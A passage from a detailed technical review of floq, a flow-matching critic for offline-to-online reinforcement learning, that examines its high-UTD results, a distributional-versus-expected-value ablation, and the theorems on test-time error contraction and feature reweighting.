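| Humanoid maze, large | 50 hours | 281 hours | 56 hours |
| Ant maze, giant | 36 hours | 107 hours | 21 hours |

Tasks with a smaller saving than fivefold could take longer with floq.

The March study compares the methods at the same ratio, which favours floq by giving it more computing time. In the giant ant maze, floq at a ratio of 32 uses about as much computation as FQL at 96. An experiment with equal computation would let FQL make more updates. This would be worth testing because FQL occasionally succeeds at ratios of 64 and 128, though its instability might prevent it from using the extra updates well.

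The team had tested ensembles and ResNets earlier, but only offline, so those tests do not fill this gap. The high-UTD experiment includes neither type of critic, although some ResNets had narrowed floq's lead offline on two of the experiment's four tasks.

### Critics built for heavy reuse

Since RLPD was published in 2023, other researchers have designed critics to stay stable under long or intensive training. Several of these critics keep the norms of their weights and features fixed, which prevents the growth that often accompanies a loss of plasticity.

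*Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces one such network, SimbaV2. It scales its hidden features and the weights of its linear layers to length 1, and uses separate learnable factors to set the scale. It also normalizes rewards and replaces the squared TD error with a loss on a distribution over possible values. These changes are meant to keep training stable with larger networks and more computation, which is also the purpose of floq.

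*XQC* (2025) presents a critic with four hidden layers of 512 units, about the size of FQL's. With batch normalization, a layer's output doesn't depend on the overall size of its weights. But if the weights keep growing, each update turns them by a smaller angle and learning slows. XQC therefore scales the weights back to length 1 after every update. It also trains on a classification loss, which helps keep the effective learning rate steady.

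Nauman and Kumar, two of the three researchers on the March study, had also worked with others in 2025 on large regularized critics trained with a classification loss. The high-UTD experiment includes none of these designs. In it, floq beats a monolithic critic with layer normalization and squared error, but a better-protected monolithic critic might close much of the gap while still computing each value in a single pass.

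Adding them would take some work. XQC, for instance, extends soft actor-critic, so it would need the same flow policy and behaviour-cloning term as floq before a comparison could isolate the critic. The designs could also complement each other, since floq's velocity field is an ordinary network that could use hyperspherical or batch normalization. If floq still gained from its flow steps with such normalization, the case for stepwise computation would be stronger.

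### Images, robots and repetition

All four tasks give the agent exact positions and joint angles. A critic that works from camera images also has to learn which parts of the image matter, and the visual features it learns must remain adaptable too. Park and colleagues tested FQL on 73 tasks, some of them image-based, and *Value Flows* (Dong et al., 2026) tested another flow-matching critic on 25 image-based tasks. Neither result shows how floq would behave with images at a UTD ratio of 64. Its relative computation might be lower, because a program could process each image once and repeat only the smaller value computation at every flow step.

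Physical robots are the obvious use for a method that saves environment steps, and *SERL* already applies RLPD to them. But very high ratios would be hard to use there. At the speed measured in the large humanoid maze, 128 floq updates take about 5 seconds, and FQL's take 0.9 seconds. A robot that chooses ten actions a second would collect 200,000 steps in less than 6 hours, but floq's updates at a ratio of 128 would take nearly 12 days. Faster hardware or a lower ratio would reduce the difference. Floq's advantage from a ratio of 8 upwards is therefore more promising for robots than its stability at 128.

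No other group appears to have published a replication of the high-UTD experiment by early December 2026. *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses floq's distilled critic in one version of its method, but its tests of policy learning use fixed datasets. *Reinforcement Learning via Fixed-point Flow Matching* (2026) includes half a million steps of online training after a million offline, and compares its method with FQL and several others, but not with floq. Its method trailed the strongest baseline offline but had the best average after the online phase. Because offline rankings can change like this once new data arrive, repeating floq's offline tests would not be enough to confirm its lead at high UTD ratios.

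## Controlled comparison: average return or whole distribution

A flow-matching critic may work well because it has learned the distribution of returns, and several groups designed their critics on this assumption. The central claim of *Unleashing Flow Policies with Distributional Critics* is that a distributional critic "unlocks superior performance" for flow policies. If learning the distribution also explained floq's success, training floq to learn more of it should not make the agent worse.

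### Why the distribution might matter

If a policy takes a short route through a maze half the time and a long one otherwise, the distribution of its returns has two peaks. Older distributional methods approximate such shapes with bins or quantiles. C51 divides the range of possible returns into 51 fixed bins and learns a probability for each. IQN (implicit quantile networks) takes a fraction between 0 and 1 as an extra input and outputs the return at that point of the distribution, so an input of 0.5 gives the median. A flow needs no bins, and Dong et al. designed *Value Flows* to capture the fine structure that bins and quantiles miss.

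They also argue that the distribution provides a stronger learning signal. A critic that has to distinguish a safe action from a gamble with the same average return needs features that capture the difference, and these features may remain useful when the policy improves and the averages change.

Distributional methods also have a good record. C51 (2017) and IQN (2018) raised scores on Atari games, although their agents still chose actions by average return.

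In *FlowCritic* (2025), Zhong, Ding and colleagues considered the kind of target that floq uses and rejected it because a single averaged number would restrict the flow to learning the expected return. Agrawalla's team agrees that such a target has this effect but doesn't consider it a drawback.

### One change to the loss

To test the assumption, Agrawalla and colleagues trained two versions of floq on recorded data from four OGBench tasks. They changed only the loss, keeping the network, the number of flow steps, the starting noise range and the other settings the same. One version used floq's expected-value backup, and the other used a distributional backup like the one Espinosa-Dice, Brantley and Sun derived in *Expressive Value Learning for Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

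Setting m, the number of value samples per TD target, to 1 instead of 8 makes floq's loss identical to the distributional loss.

The table gives the results, with the expected-value version first in each pair. The mean value is the critic's average output on the recorded data. The variance measures how much the output for a given state and action changes with the starting number.

| Task | Success, % (expected / distributional) | Mean value (expected / distributional) | Variance (expected / distributional) |
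|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid maze, large | 52 / 30 | −180 / −170 | 0.2 / 4.5 |
| Ant maze, giant | 86 / 74 | −190 / −200 | 0.1 / 0.7 |
| Two cubes | 72 / 72 | −130 / −130 | 1.1 / 6.3 |
| Humanoid maze, medium | 94 / 94 | −170 / −170 | 0.3 / 2.3 |

(The lowest possible value is −200 in all four tasks. The mazes use a discount factor of 0.995, and with two cubes the penalty can reach 2 per step.)

The distributional version never did better. It lost by 22 and 12 points in two mazes and tied on the other two tasks.

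### Similar means, different spreads

The means differ by at most 10 on a scale of 200, so both versions learned roughly the same average returns. The variances differ by a factor of about 6 to 22.

The two ties provide the clearest evidence about what floq learns. With two cubes, both versions' policies succeeded 72 per cent of the time, and both critics estimated an average return of −130. Policies that perform so similarly should have a similar spread of returns, yet one critic's variance was nearly six times the other's, so they can't both represent the return distribution. The floq critic doesn't, because its training target averages eight samples at every backup. This leaves only a sixty-fourth of the inherited variance after two backups, whereas using a single sample preserves nearly all of it.

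The small variance that remains in floq may be left over from its starting numbers and unrelated to returns. In these tasks, the starting numbers come from a range 20 wide, which has a variance of about 33. A flow that pulls them all towards one value, but not all the way, will leave some of that variance.

Agrawalla and colleagues say floq's spread is much lower than expected for the returns in these environments, but they do not report the spread of measured returns. A rough calculation suggests that the distributional version may also learn too little spread. In the large humanoid maze, a return of −170 corresponds to reaching the goal after about 380 steps. A variance of 4.5 around that return means the arrival time typically varies by about 14 steps, which seems very little for a policy that fails in 70 per cent of its test runs. The figures are averages over many states, so the calculation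 is inconclusive, but the experiment may have compared a critic that learns almost none of the spread in returns with one that learns only part of it.

The similar means are also weaker evidence than they seem, because values cluster near the lower limit. In the mazes, a value of −190 corresponds to a goal about 600 steps away, and −195 to one about 740 steps away. Two critics can have nearly equal means over the dataset and still rank the available actions differently. In the large humanoid maze, the distributional critic had the higher mean value but the less successful policy, which could be a sign of overestimation.

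### Comparison with C51 and IQN

In the March study, Agrawalla and colleagues also cite their earlier work as showing that floq outperforms C51 and IQN, but they give no scores. The October 2025 version of the *floq* paper has results for IQN but not C51.

In that version, Agrawalla and colleagues compared the methods on ten default tasks. IQN averaged 49 per cent and tuned floq 66. IQN was slightly ahead in antsoccer (54 to 49) and the 3×3 puzzle (20 to 17). More than three quarters of floq's lead came from two tasks, the giant ant maze and the medium humanoid maze. On the other eight, IQN averaged about 56 and floq about 61.

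IQN also did somewhat better than FQL, which averaged 44 on the same ten tasks. Distributional training may therefore help an ordinary critic a little, as its supporters would expect. Combining the 2025 scores with those from the March experiment allows a comparison of all four kinds of critic:

| Task | FQL | IQN | floq, distributional | floq, expected-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid maze, large | 14 | 35 | 30 | 52 |
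| Ant maze, giant | 11 | 5 | 74 | 86 |
| Two cubes | 36 | 57 | 72 | 72 |
| Humanoid maze, medium | 58 | 48 | 94 | 94 |
| **Average** | 30 | 36 | 68 | 76 |

Learning the distribution raised average performance by 6 points for ordinary critics but lowered it by 8 for flow-matching critics. Using a flow raised average performance by 46 points with expected-value training and by 32 with distributional training. Most of the gain therefore came with the flow under either training method, and even the weaker version of floq beat FQL on all four tasks.

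These differences are approximate because the scores come from two papers, IQN differs from floq in more than its lack of flow steps, and the team had tuned floq on these same tasks. But the effect of the flow is several times that of the backup, so it would still be larger if the scores changed modestly.

### Unnecessary is not the same as useless

The expected-value version of floq achieves the gain without distributional training, which is enough to show that such training is unnecessary for the gain. This conclusion would hold even if a better distributional version later outperformed the expected-value one.

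This experiment does not show that distributional training is useless or harmful, because it is not a fair trial of a well-designed distributional critic. Agrawalla and colleagues write in their March abstract that modelling return distributions "can reduce performance", and in their ICLR abstract that it "often degrades performance". The milder wording fits better, since distributional training did worse on two tasks and tied on two. In their ICML slides, they call distributional learning an "insufficient explanation" and give success rates only for the two tasks where it did worse.

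They report no error bars for the comparison. In their 2025 results, floq's standard deviation over three runs was 8 points in the large humanoid maze and 4 in the giant ant maze. The gaps of 22 and 12 points are about three times as large, so they are probably real unless the distributional version varied much more from run to run. The ties are less informative. With two cubes, floq's standard deviation was 15, which could hide a sizeable difference in either direction. In the medium humanoid maze, both versions were close to the maximum. (The expected-value version had scored 98 there in 2025, against 94 in the March comparison.)

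### Settings chosen for floq

Using the same settings for both versions isolates the effect of the loss, but the team had tuned those settings for expected-value training and did not tune the distributional version separately.

The giant ant maze shows how much this could matter. Expected-value floq scored 86 per cent there with four flow steps, but only 70 with the default eight. That 16-point difference is larger than the 12-point gap between the two losses at four steps, where the distributional version scored 74. That score still beat expected-value floq at the default setting, and the distributional version might score higher with a different number of steps.

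Another setting may have put the distributional version at a disadvantage in the giant ant maze, where floq trains two critics and uses the lower estimate in the target. If the distributional version took the lower of two single samples, it would systematically select low draws. With a discount factor of 0.995, a downward error of 0.05 at every backup can accumulate to 10, which is the difference between the mean values of floq and the distributional version in this maze.

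### Noisier targets and weaker correction

The distributional loss also makes learning an average harder, because the velocity the critic is trained to predict changes with every sample from the target network. This variation is useful for learning the distribution, but it is noise if the agent only needs to rank actions by their average return.

In the large humanoid maze, when the value is −180, one extra step to the goal lowers the return by only 0.1. A single sample from the distributional critic typically deviates from its mean by about 2.1, some twenty times as much. To average this noise down to 0.1, training would need about 450 independent targets. For floq, whose samples vary less and which averages eight of them, two or three would do. (This counts only the noise from the starting numbers, and a network can also average over similar states.)

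*Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise criticizes existing losses for "noisy single-endpoint supervision" and proposes averaging velocities over a pool of possible endpoints. This loss is one of several newer designs that the March experiment did not test. *FlowCritic* also differs from the tested version because it builds its targets from several steps of experience instead of one.

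Because the two losses in the experiment differ only in m, the team could fairly easily study the role of noise by training floq with two, four or sixteen samples per target and checking whether success changes gradually. This would not separate the effect of noise from that of spread, since a larger m reduces both. To separate them, the team could give the distributional version many single-sample targets for each recorded step and average their losses, which would reduce the noise in each update but preserve the spread.

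In an appendix, Agrawalla and colleagues raise the possibility that distributional flows have a further disadvantage. An expected-value flow learns to move all starting numbers towards the same endpoint, which also shrinks errors made along the way. A distributional flow has to keep some paths apart so that they end at different returns. An early error may therefore move a number onto a path to a different return, and later steps would not bring it back.

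The variances give it mixed support. In the large humanoid maze, where the distributional version lost the most, it reduced the standard deviation of the starting numbers by a factor of less than 3, while floq reduced it by a factor of about 13. With two cubes, however, the distributional version reduced the standard deviation even less, by a factor of about 2.3, and still matched floq.

### Where knowing the spread could help

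The distributional version had little chance to benefit from learning the spread of returns. None of the tasks is a teleport maze, where luck strongly affects the return. The score was the success rate of a policy trained to maximize average value, and in floq that policy learns from a distilled critic that copies only the average. The spread could therefore affect the policy only indirectly, by changing the critic's features or its estimates of the average.

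Other designs pass on more of the return distribution. Nahim and colleagues describe how the critic in *Unleashing Flow Policies with Distributional Critics* distils its flow into a one-pass network that outputs quantiles of the return. An agent could use these quantiles to avoid an action with a good average return but a small chance of a very poor one, or to explore where outcomes are uncertain. An expected-value critic such as floq does not supply this information because it estimates only the average.

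## Proof that later steps can correct earlier errors

If floq's success does not come from learning the spread of returns, it may come from the flow steps themselves. In 2025, Agrawalla and colleagues suggested that a critic with curved paths could correct its own errors while computing a value, but they left the mathematics for future work. The March study gives a first proof that later steps shrink earlier errors if the velocity falls steeply enough as the current number x rises.

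### What counts as recovery

Take a trained critic, one state and action, and one starting number z. The undisturbed calculation moves z to a value in K steps of length 1/K. A second calculation starts from the same z and uses the same weights, but each velocity now contains an error ξₖ:

x̃ₖ₊₁ = x̃ₖ + (1/K) · (v(x̃ₖ, k/K) + ξₖ).

Agrawalla and colleagues define test-time recovery by comparing the two results. A critic has this property if

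|x̃_K − x_K| ≤ β_K · max |ξₖ|,

where the factor β_K is below 1 and falls as K grows. The final error is then at most β_K times the largest velocity error.

With a single step, the final error equals the velocity error, so β₁ = 1. Adding steps does not automatically lower β. If the network ignores x and computes the velocity only from t, s and a, the final error is the average of all the velocity errors ξₖ. Independent random errors would partly cancel, as they do in an ensemble, but if every velocity is 1 too high, the final value is also 1 too high for any K. The definition covers this worst case, so a critic can satisfy it only if its later velocities respond to earlier errors.

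### A region that narrows

The training points for a flow-matching critic lie on straight lines from the starting range [l, u] to the TD targets. If the final values for a given state and action lie between l₁ and u₁, these lines fill the region

(1 − t)l + t·l₁ ≤ x ≤ (1 − t)u + t·u₁.

For a starting range of −100 to 0 and final values between −51 and −50, the region is 100 wide at t = 0. It narrows to between −75.5 and −25 at t = 0.5, and to between about −63 and −37.5 at t = 0.75. The study assumes that the final range is narrower than the starting range, so the region is shaped like a cone with its tip cut off.

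Inside this region, up to the time of the last step, the velocity has to satisfy the contraction condition, which the study calls the c-conic condition:

∂v/∂x ≤ −c/(1 − t), for some c between 0 and 1.

The left-hand side is the slope of the velocity, meaning how much v changes when x rises by 1. When the slope is negative, a number that is too high gets a lower velocity and a number that is too low gets a higher one, so two nearby paths move closer together. With very small steps, the gap between them shrinks at least as fast as (1 − t)^c. If c = 0.5, at most half of the gap remains at t = 0.75.

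The required slope becomes steeper towards the end because less time remains to close a gap. For a fixed target y, the ideal velocity is (y − x)/(1 − t), which Li and colleagues also use for a single endpoint. Its slope is −1/(1 − t), so it satisfies the condition for c = 1 and every smaller c.

### An early mistake and a late one

In the earlier example with K = 4, the flow goes from −90.5 to −50.5 at a constant velocity of 40. Suppose the first velocity is 12 too high, 52 instead of 40. The first step adds 13 and ends at −77.5, which is 3 too high.

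At this point the remaining distance is 27 and the remaining time is 0.75, so the ideal velocity is 36. The next three steps add 9 each and end exactly on the target. If the same mistake occurs in the last step instead, no later step can correct it:

| Time t | No mistake | First velocity 12 too high | Last velocity 12 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −90.5 | −90.5 | −90.5 |
| 0.25 | −80.5 | −77.5 | −80.5 |
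| 0.5 | −70.5 | −68.5 | −70.5 |
| 0.75 | −60.5 | −59.5 | −60.5 |
| 1 | −50.5 | −50.5 | −47.5 |

The early error shrinks from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0, while the late one leaves the result 3 too high. If the network's output did not depend on x, the early error would stay at 3. With half the ideal slope (c = 0.5), it would shrink to about 0.94.

### Theorem D.4, line by line

The study's main result on recovery, Theorem D.4, extends this calculation to any field that satisfies the contraction condition. Let δₖ be the gap x̃ₖ − xₖ between the disturbed and undisturbed paths. Subtracting one update from the other gives

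δₖ₊₁ = δₖ + (1/K) · (v(x̃ₖ, tₖ) − v(xₖ, tₖ)) + ξₖ/K, with tₖ = k/K.

By the mean value theorem, the difference between the two velocities equals δₖ times the slope at some point between x̃ₖ and xₖ. Both paths lie in the narrowing region, so this slope is at most −c/(1 − tₖ). Since 1 − tₖ = (K − k)/K, multiplying by the step length 1/K leaves −c/(K − k). For a positive gap, this gives the error recursion

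δₖ₊₁ ≤ (1 − c/(K − k)) · δₖ + ξₖ/K.

So each step shrinks the old error and adds a new one. With K = 4 and c = 1, the second, third and fourth steps multiply the old error by 2/3, 1/2 and 0, which matches the example.

An error from step j passes through all the later steps. If M = K − j − 1 steps remain, they multiply it by

(1 − c)(1 − c/2)(1 − c/3) … (1 − c/M).

This product shrinks in proportion to M^(−c), because 1 − c/m is close to e^(−c/m) for large m and 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M grows like the logarithm of M. With c = 0.5, the product is 0.273 for M = 4 and 0.140 for M = 16, so quadrupling the number of remaining steps roughly halves the remaining error.

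The last stage of the proof adds up the errors from all the steps. Each enters with weight 1/K, and the error from step j shrinks to at most a constant times (K − j)^(−c). The sum 1 + 2^(−c) + … + K^(−c) grows like K^(1−c), and dividing it by K gives the bound

|δ_K| ≤ C · K^(−c) · max |ξₖ|,

in which C does not depend on K. In the main text, Agrawalla and colleagues describe β_K as proportional to a negative power of K. The theorem establishes this only as an upper limit.

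If every velocity is 1 too high and the slope is exactly −c/(1 − t), the sum simplifies to (1 − c/2)(1 − c/3) … (1 − c/K). The final errors are then:

| Steps K | c = 0 | c = 0.25 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.752 | 0.547 | 0.250 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.640 | 0.393 | 0.125 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.541 | 0.280 | 0.063 |

Most of the remaining error comes from the later steps. With c = 0.5 and eight steps, the last step's error contributes 0.125 to the total of 0.393, and the first step's only 0.026.

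### Why the sign of the slope matters

General error bounds for flow matching usually grow along the path. In *Error Bounds for Flow Matching Methods* (2023), the bound rises exponentially with the integral of the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the velocity can increase or decrease with x. *Distribution estimation via Flow Matching with Lipschitz guarantees* (2025) adds that this exponential factor is unavoidable in a general setting.

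A Lipschitz constant measures the size of a slope but not its sign. The ideal field's constant is 1/(1 − t), and its integral from 0 to 1 − 1/K is the logarithm of K. A general bound based on this constant would therefore allow errors to grow by a factor of K, even though the ideal field shrinks them.

A one-sided bound on the slope retains the slope's sign. *FréchetFlow* (2026) uses such a bound to analyse flow matching for non-Euclidean data and describes it as standard in the stability analysis of differential equations. The mathematics behind Theorem D.4 is therefore well established, and the new claim is that training gives critics the required negative slope.

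### Do trained critics contract?

Agrawalla and colleagues argue that contraction should arise naturally because the flow carries a wide range of starting numbers into a narrow final range, so paths must move closer together. The width of the region shrinks with 1 − t, which suggests a contraction rate of 1/(1 − t). Training covers all times and the whole width of the region, so it should remove most stretches where paths spread apart.

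The first part of this argument only shows that paths contract overall. A field could pull them together early and then move them in parallel, leaving later errors uncorrected. Dense supervision makes this unlikely, because such a field would fit the training velocities badly at later times. However, a small fitting error does not guarantee the right slope everywhere, since the learned velocity can stay close to the ideal line and still be flat or rise over short stretches.

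Contraction is not automatic. The first version of floq ignored x, so its slope was zero. The final design avoids this, but its histogram input may still make steep slopes hard to learn near the end. With a starting range 20 wide, eight steps and a single fixed target, the training points at the last step span only 2.5. The ideal velocity changes by 20 across that span, but the bell curve that encodes x has a standard deviation of 16, so the network receives very similar histograms at both ends.

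The March study does not measure the slope, but its figures for how much the critic's output varies with the starting number allow a rough estimate. In the large humanoid maze, eight steps shrink the standard deviation of the starting numbers about 13-fold, as a field with c ≈ 0.7 would. With two cubes, the reduction is about 5.5-fold, which corresponds to c ≈ 0.5. Trained critics therefore seem to contract substantially on average, but the theorem's c is a minimum that must hold at every time and every point in the region.

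The theorem also has no counterpart for monolithic critics. Agrawalla and colleagues point out that ordinary training does not explicitly teach a network to contract, so recovery is not guaranteed. But the proof does not rule out that a ResNet's later blocks learn to correct errors from earlier ones, and experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

### Steep slopes near the end

The contraction condition sets a minimum strength for the correction but no maximum. If the slope is too steep, a step overshoots. At the last step, a slope of −10/(1 − t) would turn an error of 1 into an error of −9.

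The printed proof misses this case because it treats the recursion as if it also limited the size of negative gaps. The study's smoothness assumption can repair the proof. It limits the size of the slope to L/(1 − t) for some constant L, so the factor in step k lies between 1 − L/(K − k) and 1 − c/(K − k). When many steps remain, both bounds are close to 1 and errors shrink. Only the last few steps can enlarge an error, and their number depends on L but not on K.

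The rate K^(−c) therefore still holds, but the constant C depends on L and can be large. If L = 10, the last four steps could together multiply an earlier error by up to 9 × 4 × 7/3 × 3/2 = 126. Even with C = 10 and c = 0.5, the bound falls below 1 only for K above 100, whereas Agrawalla and colleagues used between 4 and 16 steps in their tuned floq critics. With so few steps, the theorem does not guarantee recovery unless C is small.

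### Keeping both paths inside the region

The contraction condition applies only inside the narrowing region, so the proof must also show that the disturbed path stays there. To show this, the study assumes that the velocity near each edge points inwards by at least some margin, and it requires every ξₖ to be smaller than that margin. The theorem therefore covers only small errors, although the definition of recovery allows errors of any size.

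In the example with final values between −51 and −50, even the ideal field has a margin of less than 0.5 at the start. The error of 12 is far larger than the theorem's guarantee covers, and the path recovers only because the ideal field contracts everywhere. A wider final range would allow larger errors, but contraction would then have to hold over a larger region.

The argument for staying inside also has a gap. It shows only that numbers already in a thin strip along the edge cannot cross it. If the slope is steep, a number farther inside could jump over the whole strip in one of the last few steps. Agrawalla and colleagues suggest that clipping the network's velocities during training could enforce the inward margin, but clipping only at the edge would not rule out such jumps.

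### Which value does the critic recover?

Both paths in the definition use the same trained network, so recovery means returning to the answer that network would have given without the disturbance, even if that answer is wrong. If the target network supplies −60.5 when the true value is −50.5, a well-trained flow will move its numbers to −60.5, and stronger contraction will make it do so more reliably.

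Correcting wrong targets requires a change in training instead. In *Retimed Bellman Flows* (2026), Xu, Chen and Yan redesign the velocity targets of critics that learn return distributions. They aim to remove a bias that can arise when a method reuses the same starting noise for the current value and the next state's value. They note that the network supplying the targets can still have errors.

The theorem can be applied to the TD target y by treating the ideal field as the undisturbed one and the trained network's misfit as the error ξₖ. Because the ideal field has c = 1, its last step removes every earlier error, and the final value differs from y by the last misfit divided by K. This would be an advantage if the network fits the last step well, although y itself can still be wrong. But the last misfit may grow with K, since a larger K moves that step closer to t = 1, where the ideal slope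 is steepest. If the network's output does not depend on x, the misfit grows in proportion to K, which cancels the gain from dividing by K.

In the study's experiments, running early steps with outdated weights comes close to the theorem's setting, because the old velocities act as errors ξₖ. Adding noise to the training targets instead changes the learned field, so the theorem does not imply robustness to that noise.

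### More steps after training

The theorem keeps the velocity field fixed as K grows, and the definition also refers to a single set of trained weights. This suggests that a user could train a critic once and make it more robust later by adding steps. In 2025, Agrawalla and colleagues presented extra steps as a possible way to get better values at test time.

Agrawalla and colleagues are less optimistic in their ICML slides, where they report that floq networks, which they train with a fixed number of steps, do not generalize to longer integrations. Choosing a larger K therefore means training another critic, whose slope and smoothness may differ. The bound does not determine whether that critic will be better, and in the giant ant maze, critics with more than 4 steps were worse.

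### A probabilistic version

Agrawalla and colleagues expect trained critics to satisfy the contraction condition in practice, but assume it at every point of the region to keep the proof simple. They also sketch a weaker version in which the condition holds with probability at least 1 − δ for points drawn from the training distribution, and the inward margin holds over most of the boundary. The original proof no longer works under these weaker assumptions, because a field could contract almost everywhere while nearly every path still passes through the small set of points where it does not.

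They consider such fields very rare, because the exceptional points would have to line up with the paths the critic takes. A full proof would first show that a typical path spends only a small fraction of its steps at exceptional points. It would then control the damage from those steps with a martingale or concentration argument, which limits how far a sum of random effects is likely to stray. This would give a bound of the same form, C · K^(−c′), that holds with high probability over starting numbers.

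Agrawalla and colleagues omit this proof as too technical, which leaves both stages open. Harmful fields are rare among all possible fields, but training may still produce them. The learned paths may also leave the training distribution, because they bend while the training points lie on straight lines. A path of 4 to 16 steps gives bad steps little chance to average out, and the position of a bad step matters. With c = 0.5, eight steps and unit errors, one step without contraction raises the final error from 0.393 to 0.395 if it is the second step, but to 0.661 if it is the last.

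Measuring ∂v/∂x along the paths of trained critics would test the condition more directly. It would take only one extra derivative per step and show whether contraction weakens near the end, where failure does the most damage.

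## A linear model of how the critic adapts without changing its features

Test-time recovery happens within a single calculation, while the weights stay fixed, so it doesn't explain why a critic would still learn well after millions of updates towards moving TD targets. Agrawalla and colleagues propose a second mechanism for this, in which a flow-matching critic follows a moving target partly by changing how much of each early step's result reaches the output. This reduces the need to overwrite features the critic has already learned. They demonstrate the mechanism for a critic whose steps are all linear, because the whole calculation then reduces to one formula.

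### Gains and features

Let p be the list of numbers that describes the state and action. At step k, the linear critic multiplies the current number by a gain gₖ and adds a term from a feature vector uₖ, so the velocity is gₖx + uₖ·p. With K steps of length 1/K, starting from x₀ = z, this gives

xₖ = (1 + gₖ/K) · xₖ₋₁ + (1/K) · uₖ·p.

Each step has its own gain and its own feature vector. Whatever step k adds then passes through all the later steps, and each of them multiplies it by its own factor. If the starting numbers average zero, the average output is w·p, where

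w = β₁u₁ + β₂u₂ + … + β_K u_K,

βₖ = (1/K) · (1 + gₖ₊₁/K) · (1 + gₖ₊₂/K) · … · (1 + g_K/K).

(If they average something else, every state and action gets the same extra constant.)

Suppose the critic takes two steps of length 0.5, with u₁ = (2, 0) and u₂ = (0, 2). If the second gain is 0, both coefficients are 0.5 and w = (1, 1). If the second gain is 2, the second step doubles the value it receives from the first, so β₁ = 1, β₂ is still 0.5, and w = (2, 1). For the input p = (1, 1) and a start at 0, raising the second gain from 0 to 2 raises the output from 2 to 3 without changing either feature vector.

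The first gain multiplies only the starting number, so it has no effect on w. The last coefficient is always 1/K. A critic with K steps therefore has K − 1 gains that can reweight features, and a critic with one step has none.

### Theorem 6.1

The ordinary critic in this comparison also computes w·p, but its w is a product of layers. In a plain linear network w is the product of the layer weights uₜ, and in a linear ResNet it is the product of the factors (I + uₜ), where I leaves the input unchanged. Theorem 6.1 considers a stretch of training during which all the uₜ stay fixed, in both kinds of critic:

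- The monolithic critic's output cannot change. If it does change, at least one uₜ must have changed.
- The flow-matching critic's output can still change through the gains. With m counting training steps, the coefficients change at the rate dβₖ/dm = βₖ · Σ (dgⱼ/dm)/(K + gⱼ), summed over the later steps j > k.

When the features are free to change as well, the product rule splits the change in w into two parts:

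dw/dm = Σ βₖ · duₖ/dm + Σ (dβₖ/dm) · uₖ.

Agrawalla and colleagues call the first sum feature learning and the second feature reweighting. In their linear model, only the flow-matching critic has the second.

The study adds a lemma about ensembles. Suppose several linear critics with weight vectors w₁, w₂, … train separately, and the agent combines their outputs in fixed proportions. The result is a single linear critic whose weight vector is the average of theirs, and under gradient descent this average follows the same equation as one critic trained alone. If the members stop changing, so does the ensemble. The same is true of a flow-matching critic whose gains are all zero, because its w is the plain average of its feature vectors. This resembles the failure of the first version of floq, which ignored the current number and behaved like an ordinary critic.

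The lemma depends on the fixed proportions, because an ensemble that learned how to weight its members could reweight them too. The lemma also implies that a linear ensemble performs no better than a single critic. Real ensembles of FQL critics did modestly better than one, so the linear model evidently leaves out some of what makes a larger critic useful.

### What moves the gains

The theorem allows the gains to change, but the direction of change depends on the training, which treats each step as a separate regression. Step k learns to predict y − z from p and the point (1 − t)z + ty, where t = (k − 1)/K. The TD target y appears in both the input and the desired output, so when y changes, the best gain usually changes too.

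Agrawalla and colleagues derive the gain's rate of change. Setting it to zero shows where the gain settles if the features stay fixed:

gₖ = [t(q − b·uₖ) − (1 − t)σ²] / [t²q + (1 − t)²σ²].

Here q is the average of y², b is the average of y times p, and σ² is the variance of the starting numbers. They conclude that the gains respond directly when b and q drift, and that this lets the critic quickly reweight its old features.

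But the response need not be in the right direction. In the two-step example, assume that the two components of p are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1, that σ² = 1, and that the target is itself a linear function of p. The features stay at (2, 0) and (0, 2):

| Weights of the target | Second gain settles at | Weights of the critic |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −0.67 | (0.67, 1) |
| (2, 1) | 0.67 | (1.33, 1) |
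| (−2, 1) | 0.67 | (1.33, 1) |

When the target moves from (1, 1) to (2, 1), the change in gain moves the critic part of the way toward it. If the target moves to (−2, 1) instead, the gain changes by the same amount, but this takes the critic further from the target. The change is the same because both new targets have the same q and b·u₂, and no other term in the formula differs between them.

This happens because of how flow matching trains each step. The second gain determines how much of u₁ reaches the output, but u₁ doesn't appear in the second step's loss. In training, the second step's input is a mixture of z and the true target, not the number the first step would produce. When the critic computes a value, the first step still supplies its old feature, so the new gain may amplify the wrong feature.

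### Where the features end up

If the features can train too, each step can fit a linear target with weights w* exactly, by setting

uₖ = w*/(1 − t) and gₖ = −1/(1 − t).

This gain is the ideal slope from the theorem on test-time recovery, and it doesn't depend on w*. After training on one linear target and then on another, the gains are back where they were and all the lasting change is in the features. Reweighting can help only on the way there. (The proof of the theorem treats a gain as always moving when uₖ and gₖ are non-zero, but here both are non-zero and the gain has stopped.)

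At the last step the ideal gain is −K, so the factor 1 + g_K/K is zero and the critic discards everything the earlier steps added. The output then depends only on the last feature vector. Perfect recovery therefore conflicts with reweighting, because a late step that erases early errors also erases early features.

Real critics are probably some way from this extreme. TD targets are not linear in the state and action, and the part that the features can't explain changes the best gain. The spread of floq's outputs suggested contraction rates c of about 0.5 to 0.7. At those rates, in a linear critic with eight steps and gains of −c/(1 − t), the first feature's coefficient would be 8 to 21 per cent of the last one's, so some reweighting would still be possible.

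### Is the comparison fair?

The first half of Theorem 6.1 is nearly true by construction. The monolithic model has no parameters other than the uₜ, so freezing them leaves nothing to train, whereas the flow model still has trainable gains. The result depends heavily on which parameters are labelled features. In the ResNet version, the factors (I + uₜ) count as features and stay frozen, but the corresponding factors (1 + gₖ/K) in the flow model count as gains and remain trainable.

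Critics that don't use flow matching can also reweight their features. Tang and Munos (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning*, write the value function as V = Φω, where Φ holds the features of every state and ω is a last layer of trainable weights. Updating only ω is classic linear TD learning. In their simulations on 100 random decision problems, the value error fell faster when ω learned at ten times the rate of the features, and fastest when ω was set to its best value for the current features at every step. *Two-Timescale Networks for Nonlinear Value Function Approximation* builds a method on this division and proves that it converges. A nonlinear network learns the features slowly while a fast linear method learns the values on top of them.

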